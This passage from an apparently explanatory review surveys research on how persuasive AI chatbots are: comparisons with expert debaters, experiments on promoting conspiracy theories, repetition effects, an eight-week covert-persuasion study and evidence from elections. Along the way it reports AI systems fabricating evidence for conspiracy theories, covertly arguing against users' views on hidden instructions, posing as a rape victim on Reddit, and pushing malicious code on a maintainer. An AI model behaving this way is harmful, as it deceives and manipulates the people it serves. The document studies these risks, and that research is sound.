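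This is consistent with Pennycook's point about addressing what people believe. Giving some of the tailored chatbots the participant's written reasons in advance helped little, but a chatbot without them could learn the same things by talking to the participant. Tailoring a message to someone's demographic group is also different from answering an objection they have just made.

### Against skilled human persuaders

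Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI models and people were about equally persuasive overall. The results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation. Most of the human persuaders in such research have been ordinary volunteers, so it is still unclear how AI compares with professional persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison in nearly 19,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They gave the human persuaders time to prepare and prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the policies everyone argued about. The table shows each group's effect on opinions compared with a non-political conversation.

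| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
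| AI limited to human speed and length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | None | About 13 to 14 |

No individual did better than the AI. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

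The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

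This is the best evidence that information gives AI its advantage. But the limit changed the speed, the length and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The number of claims also doesn't seem to be the only factor. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which means they made only four or five. They still persuaded people as well as the slowed AI did with about 12. Perhaps they chose better claims or explained them better.

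The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. This does not necessarily conflict with Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiment, in which stories worked and arguments alone did not. The doorstep conversations took place face to face and aimed to reduce prejudice, whereas these were typed and mostly about policy. The persuaders here also chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when they had no good facts or when a partner seemed hard to convince.

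Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be more persuasive than strangers but not than someone the audience already knows and trusts. Having to type may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

The expert-persuader experiments support the view that people respond to anything that looks like evidence, rather than recognising good evidence and responding to that. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned something. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

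False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive either. In one of the *Science* experiments, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than a model told only to provide information. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Highly persuasive models may therefore make more false claims simply because they make more claims overall.

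Nobody yet knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people may use a rule of thumb that longer arguments are stronger.

The first two explanations describe something close to reasoning, though the person still has to take the chatbot's word for each fact. The third describes a poor cue. If a chatbot gives the resident 37 facts in favour of the bus lane, she might take the number as a sign that the case is strong. But an operator could probably have told the same chatbot to produce 37 facts against the lane, in which case the number shows only which side the operator chose.

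Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the number of claims and their quality independently, as Petty and colleagues did with arguments and sources. They could also tell some participants that the chatbot has instructions to argue for one side and could have argued for the other. If those participants gave less weight to the length of the list, they would at least be treating the length as evidence about the source.

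People may find it easier to be wary of a persuader than to spot its false statements. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined a team's experiments and found that short warnings cut chatbots' effects on political beliefs by about 48%. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's overall trust in AI. People are also less persuaded by a chatbot when they think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

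### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a chatbot should be able to talk them into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were rated false in fact-checking.

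In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and almost as successfully, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against them. Participants said the arguments for conspiracy theories were stronger and taught them more new information than the arguments against.

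Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth, which the average effects don't show. In the first experiment, the chatbot changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of participants when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. It seems easier to persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it than to make them sure of it.

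The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction.

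This result limits what follows from listeners' failure to detect falsehoods. Listeners might not notice which claims are false, but a persuader who can make only true claims usually has less to say for a false conclusion. The truth can therefore have an advantage even among listeners who check nothing, but only if whoever controls the chatbot requires it to be accurate.

Requiring accuracy does not remove the problem, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. It could tell the resident that buses in another city slowed down after a bus lane opened, without mentioning that roadworks caused the delay. Such omissions probably explain much of the remaining 4.6 points. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker examining one sentence at a time would find little wrong, the chatbots in all three GPT-4o experiments increased people's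 belief in the theories.

A fourth experiment gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction or refused to follow it. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three developers had not done so in the models tested.

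Costello and colleagues also found that corrections worked. After the first experiment, participants who had talked to the chatbot promoting a theory had another conversation, in which a model told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but outside an experiment a correction would rarely come straight away or be matched to the exact false claims the person had read.

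In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically reliable. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they come to believe privately, although no participants posted anything.

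### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots were asked to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

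The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was no better at getting people to sign. In the second, giving information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

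The effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated across conditions. This alone is weak evidence, because the two experiments had only 15 and eight conditions, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced. The direct comparison between instructions is more convincing. In that comparison, information still worked, but less well than the alternatives.

The likely explanation is that the people who change their minds are mostly not the people who decide to sign. Conversations changed opinions mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A supporter may only need to be asked, and to feel that signing is something she can do now, rather than to hear more facts about nuclear weapons. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election experiment. Chatbots made supporters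 of the candidate they argued for slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no detectable effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters were to say so.

In the last of the expert-persuader experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to describe what individual donations achieve rather than give general information about the cause. The result shows that facts about an action can persuade people to take it, but giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is very different from donating regularly.

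### How long one conversation lasts

Most of the effect of a single political conversation fades. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained some weeks later.

The expert-persuader study had a longer follow-up period, of five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to about 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first.

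These figures also help test whether people had merely responded to a flood of claims. According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that people form without much thought should fade faster. The AI's long, rapid messages gave participants less time to think of objections, yet its effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders. The comparison is a weak test, though, because so little of either effect remained.

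The change in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better, at least for the two months that Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed it. Answering a person's own evidence for a belief may remove their reasons for believing it, whereas someone with a new opinion about a policy will soon hear arguments against it. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of conversation over the same period.

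The immediate effects may also be hard to reproduce outside experiments. Researchers paid most of these participants to sit through several minutes of argument, whereas someone uninterested in the topic can normally close the window after one message. Anyone trying to persuade many people may therefore find it harder to get them into a conversation than to change their minds during it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. An eight-week field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), also found little change.

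## What repetition adds, in the laboratory and in everyday use

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. But someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same view from it many times, and the effect might then last or grow, depending partly on what the chatbot repeats.

Suppose the resident's chatbot favours the bus lane. It could tell her every week, without giving a reason, that the lane will shorten journeys. It could give the same reason every week, that buses now queue behind cars. Or it could give a new argument each week, first about the queues, then about a bus lane in another city, then about the traffic lights.

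People call all of these repetition, but some give her better reasons to change her mind than others. After the first week, the bare statement gives her almost no new evidence. Hearing about the queues again helps only if she missed something the first time. A new argument can give her new evidence, but a chatbot arguing for one side will leave out whatever counts against that side.

### Why familiar claims seem truer

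People tend to judge a statement truer because they have met it before, even if it comes with no supporting argument. This is called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, after asking people to rate the truth of plausible statements in three separate sessions. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half the statements were repeats. Ratings of the repeated statements rose each time, as much for false statements as for true ones.

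Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for the many small studies that found no effect and seem to have gone unpublished. The effect varied a lot between studies, but it appeared in both children and 80-year-olds, and it persisted when researchers paid participants to be accurate.

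The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to process when they have come across it before, and take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because true statements tend to come up more often than any particular false one. People also rate statements as truer when they appear in an easy-to-read font, which suggests that ease matters even without repetition. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that reversed the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Both explanations could be true, since a more coherent statement should also be easier to process.

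Each further repetition adds less to how true a statement seems. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people obscure trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants in the first experiment rated the truth of statements they had seen at 4.49 out of 6 on average, and new ones at 3.76. In both experiments, ratings kept rising with more repetitions, but the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 showings to 20 would add about as much as going from 5 to 10.

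Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that the effect also weakens with time, though it was present immediately after the first showing and after a day, a week and a month.

Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe statements that contradicted what they already knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". They proposed that people often don't check a familiar-sounding statement against their knowledge. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for a political subject. The effect may have a limit, but reviewers disagree about where it is. Hassan and Barber cite evidence that repetition increases belief even in "The earth is a perfect square", while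 Ye and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

The effect of repetition seems to depend a good deal on what people do when they first read a statement. Several studies have reduced the effect by asking participants to judge the statement's accuracy at that point, or by warning them beforehand that some statements would be false. In one study, labelling a false headline "disputed" made little difference, but labelling it "false" eliminated the effect. Chatbot users could be vulnerable to the effect because they are usually trying to get something done and have little reason to judge each sentence as they read it.

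It is less clear that repetition changes political opinions in the same way. According to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, most studies used trivia, though a few found the effect with opinions and consumer testimonials. People have no stake in trivia such as how long giraffes are pregnant. Also, a person who becomes slightly more confident that a policy reduces poverty may still oppose it because of its cost.

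### Hearing the same argument again

In *Effects of message repetition and position on cognitive response, recall, and persuasion* (1979), John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a whole recorded argument one, three or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but fell again after five, whether or not the students had initially liked the proposal.

Cacioppo and Petty also asked the students to write down their thoughts. With repetition, objections became less common at first and then more common, while memory for the arguments kept improving. The researchers concluded that the first few repetitions give listeners more chances to understand the arguments and their implications. After that, listeners become bored or feel pressured, and start looking for faults. If this is right, repetition should help strong arguments more than weak ones, because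 thinking about a weak argument exposes its faults. The same researchers found that pattern in a later experiment.

Agreement fell in this experiment, whereas Hassan and Barber's truth ratings kept rising even after 27 showings. The results probably differ because nobody was trying to persuade Hassan and Barber's participants of anything. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. More repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

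A chatbot could probably delay this suspicion by rewording the argument, or by repeating it over several weeks instead of a few minutes, but neither would give the user a better reason to accept the conclusion.

### Counting one report five times

People can also give repetition too much weight because they mistake it for new evidence. The stranger at the bus stop shows how large that mistake can be. In the earlier calculation, he would say that the lane will shorten journeys 60% of the time if this is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Dividing 60 by 40 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which measures the strength of his report as evidence. To update her belief, the resident expresses it as odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiplies:

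new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her 30% belief gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.64, a probability of about 39%. If five independent strangers made the same claim, she should multiply by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total. Her odds would be 3.25, a probability of about 76%.

If one stranger makes the claim five times, or five neighbours repeat it after all hearing it from him, she should stay close to 39%. If she treats the five reports as independent, she will wrongly reach 76%.

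In a 2003 paper, the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called this mistake persuasion bias. In their model, people talk repeatedly with those around them and treat everything they hear as new information. A person's influence then depends on how much they know, how many people listen to them, and who listens to those people. The neighbours in DeGroot's model who kept moving towards an unchanging chatbot's answer made the same mistake.

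A model can show what follows if people make this mistake, but not how often they make it. Research on eyewitnesses provides some related evidence. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility independently of repetition* examines how misleading information after an event affects people's memory of it. Repeating the misinformation generally made it more influential, but spreading the repetitions over several sources had no additional effect. People seem not to have given extra weight to agreement between sources, although several sources should normally count for more than one source repeating itself. But these studies measured memories of an event, whereas persuasion bias concerns how people update their beliefs.

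In the trivia experiments, truth ratings rise by less with each repetition, which suggests that people rarely give every repetition the full weight of a new source. If the resident did, her belief would rise from 30% to 39%, 49%, 59%, 68% and 76%, with the fifth report adding almost as much as the first. People are probably more likely to make this mistake when they can't recognise a repetition, for instance when a chatbot rewords a claim or when friends pass on its answers without saying where they got them.

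### Eight weeks of hidden argument

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a chatbot that people use for ordinary tasks kept quietly favouring one side. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like commercial services, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled, and 3,160 of those who remained active took part in the experiment.

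Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service, which the researchers paid them to use for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could import its notes on their preferences. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the topic only where it fitted naturally, such as in conversations about jobs or taxes, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 people used the ordinary version. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and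 it is easy to mention when people ask about work or money.

After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The researchers call this statistically significant because they tested for an effect in one direction only, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations. Seven weekly surveys during that period detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

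The researchers had also picked 632 people using the ordinary version to talk once, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About four in five took the survey. The conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the hidden arguments. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments shifted it by 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

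The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because its effect was measured immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded at the same rate as GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* experiments, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would have remained after a month, still about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

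### Why the hidden arguments achieved so little

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The chatbot had about 65 conversations with each person in the hidden-argument group but mentioned basic income in only about two of them. It also worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it.

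Low exposure explains only part of the result. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives 0.068 standard deviations among the people reached, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone who never received an argument.

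The arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In another test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either instructed to present it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that the brevity mattered, since a chatbot with an undisclosed slant can evidently persuade people when the conversation is about the subject it is slanted on.

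The effect may also have faded with time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suited to mentioning basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one at any point in the week before it. But people who had one in the last 24 hours may have differed from the others in ways that explain the gap.

The researchers also checked whether people who received more arguments changed their opinions more. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

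This is only weak evidence that additional arguments have no effect. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the second, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. Comparing one argument with two is also little guide to what twenty would do.

The experiment also left unclear whether trust makes hidden persuasion more effective. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

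Users who received the hidden arguments scored the service slightly higher than other users did for seeming biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and for trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they trusted it as much as other users and used it about as often during the eight weeks.

The researchers conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because stronger persuasion would be easier to notice and might drive users away. They mention that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was too blatant to stay secret. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants recognised the open conversation as persuasion far more clearly than they did the hidden arguments,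 yet the open conversation changed their views ten times as much.

Despite its length, the experiment barely tested repetition, since the average person saw basic income mentioned about twice. It also did not test deep attachment. People used the service for everyday tasks, had done so for only four weeks when the hidden arguments began, and trusted it only moderately. Month-long trials that try to create a bond come closer to testing attachment. The experiment did not test sustained open argument either, because its only open attempt at persuasion was a single conversation. A chatbot that a person confides in every evening, or one that openly argues the same case every week with new evidence, might have quite different effects.

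### Four weekly discussions in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeated open argument. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot. Each person always talked to the same model about the same topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The model had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument and to keep the person on the subject. On-screen prompts encouraged participants to challenge the model in return. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

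*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people's convictions changed little over the four weeks. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking more. The link with enjoying thinking is hard to explain if chatbots persuade mainly people who don't think about what they read.

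The title claims more than this design can show. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations or talked about something else, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. The models also weren't instructed to argue for a particular conclusion. Someone who already accepted the evidence on climate change might have found little to disagree about, and if their convictions stayed the same, that doesn't show that repeated argument fails.

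The researchers assigned the four models at random, so comparisons between models are sound. But they measured trust and personality without randomly assigning them. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may simply be more willing to say that an AI changed their mind. The researchers measured trust again before each conversation, so earlier persuasive conversations could also have raised it. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the analysis includes only the 770 who completed everything and passed the quality checks. People who found the chatbot annoying or unconvincing may have been more likely to leave.

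### Why is so little AI persuasion visible outside studies?

Tadepalli looked for AI's influence in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, which may seem surprising if chatbots can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. If Republican advertisements had persuaded voters late in the campaign, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

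The election result is weaker evidence than it looks. AI-generated advertisements mostly work like other advertisements, which have small effects whoever makes them, while the striking results in experiments came from conversations. Many other things influence elections, and when polls can be wrong by four points, nobody could detect a one-point shift caused by AI. Still, the lack of any large effect counts against the idea that campaigns already have an overwhelmingly persuasive tool.

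Tadepalli and Simon give a similar explanation. They argue that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that experiments guarantee attention. Tadepalli describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average effect across all the voters it texted would have been only 0.17 points. In *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a feature in *Science*, the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports an even lower rate, with only 73 out of 8,000 people willing to talk about politics with an AI.

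The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than one would expect from the low cost of producing text.

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion easier in other ways too. Volunteers may hold their views less firmly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Simon adds that views people already hold are harder to change. The eight-week experiment supports their point about attention, because passing mentions barely changed people's opinions, while one open conversation changed a comparable group's opinions substantially.

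Others think the experiments may underestimate what AI can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where it reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. It did this partly by lying, for example by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Most experiments forbid such deception, but someone using AI to mislead people would allow it.

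The Zurich case is a rare example of AI changing minds in public, but it doesn't address the point about attention, because people post on that forum to have their views challenged. The two percentiles also measure different things, since one is based on ratings of quality and the other on changes of mind. Linch accepts that AI's impact outside studies looks modest, and gives this more weight than the experiments. He estimates that current AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general, which includes building relationships and holding attention as well as winning arguments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he argues that AI could still surpass the best human persuaders in the near future.

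Studies of elections and social media may also miss important ways that AI influences people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Fooling one recruiter or programmer doesn't require the attention of millions of voters. AISI notes, however, that such examples don't show how effective AI is at influencing people. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out most of these uses, so the examples don't contradict his findings.

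*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion depends heavily on how long people spend in personal contact with the persuader, which would help explain why friends and partners seem so influential. If so, AI could have a very large effect without being unusually skilled, provided people spend enough time with it. The eight-week experiment shows that time alone isn't enough, since 65 conversations produced only about two mentions of the subject. But those conversations were mostly about practical tasks, and people who talk to a chatbot about their lives would give it more chances to raise the subject.

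A campaign has to interest strangers in a conversation, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention but has to wait for the right subject or risk annoying them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In about one conversation in 10,000, the user asked for a voting recommendation. A user who asks for one is already paying attention and has raised the subject herself, so her conversation is much closer to the open conversation in the experiment than to the eight weeks that came before it.

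## How people decide whether to trust a chatbot's advice

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote usually can't check its recommendation, so she has to judge it by her ideas about machines in general, anything she has heard about this chatbot, the way it talks, and anything she remembers about how its earlier answers turned out.

### What people believe about machines

The first research on this used programs that gave forecasts or estimates without arguing for them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it would have served them better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", after finding that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both findings could be true if people trust a machine readily until they see it fail.

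Unlike those programs, chatbots let people argue back, although people may not do so. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought their partner was an AI and others thought it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, and it always argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

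In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. People who see no point in trying to change their partner's mind have less reason to object, and Tomaino thinks this leaves them more open to the other side. Few people care much about when to exercise, though, and they might defend a view that mattered to them even to an AI.

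People also say they are more willing to hear opposing views from a machine. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Everyone read the same message arguing against their own position on a policy, but the researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Readers who thought it came from an AI were more receptive, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile to the other side.

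The readers believed that AI knew more than a person, was less biased and was not trying to persuade them. The last belief is wrong whenever an operator has told a chatbot which side to take. Tormala also notes that the research did not account for whether the messages were accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread. People can also listen with an open mind and still disagree.

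Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected AI to have a similar advantage but found the opposite. Participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 when they knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Those who knew it was an AI saw it as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, but there was no clear sign that they argued with it less.

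The true gap may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and similar people stayed in the AI group. If none of those 87 changed their minds, including them would reduce the human-label group's average drop to about 9 points, only slightly more than the AI group's.

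Two other studies found little difference. A follow-up to the original conspiracy experiments, using nearly the same method, found that the label didn't matter. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT talked to people about false political beliefs and was presented as a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. People changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to an expert, but the ChatGPT label had no such effect.

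The results probably depend on whom people compare the AI with. The readers in Lu and colleagues' study compared it with someone arguing for the other side, who people tend to assume is biased. A machine can easily seem fairer than such an opponent, but not fairer than a journalist or an expert. Even the comparison with political opponents doesn't always favour AI. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the other side of politics, and were no more willing to read it.

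### What people are told about the source

If beliefs about AI have such mixed effects, labelling a text as AI-generated should not reliably make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read one of four messages that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labelled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or gave it no label.

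On average, support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 after people read the messages. The increase was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. It was 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so people missing the label does not explain the similar results. Among older participants, however, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

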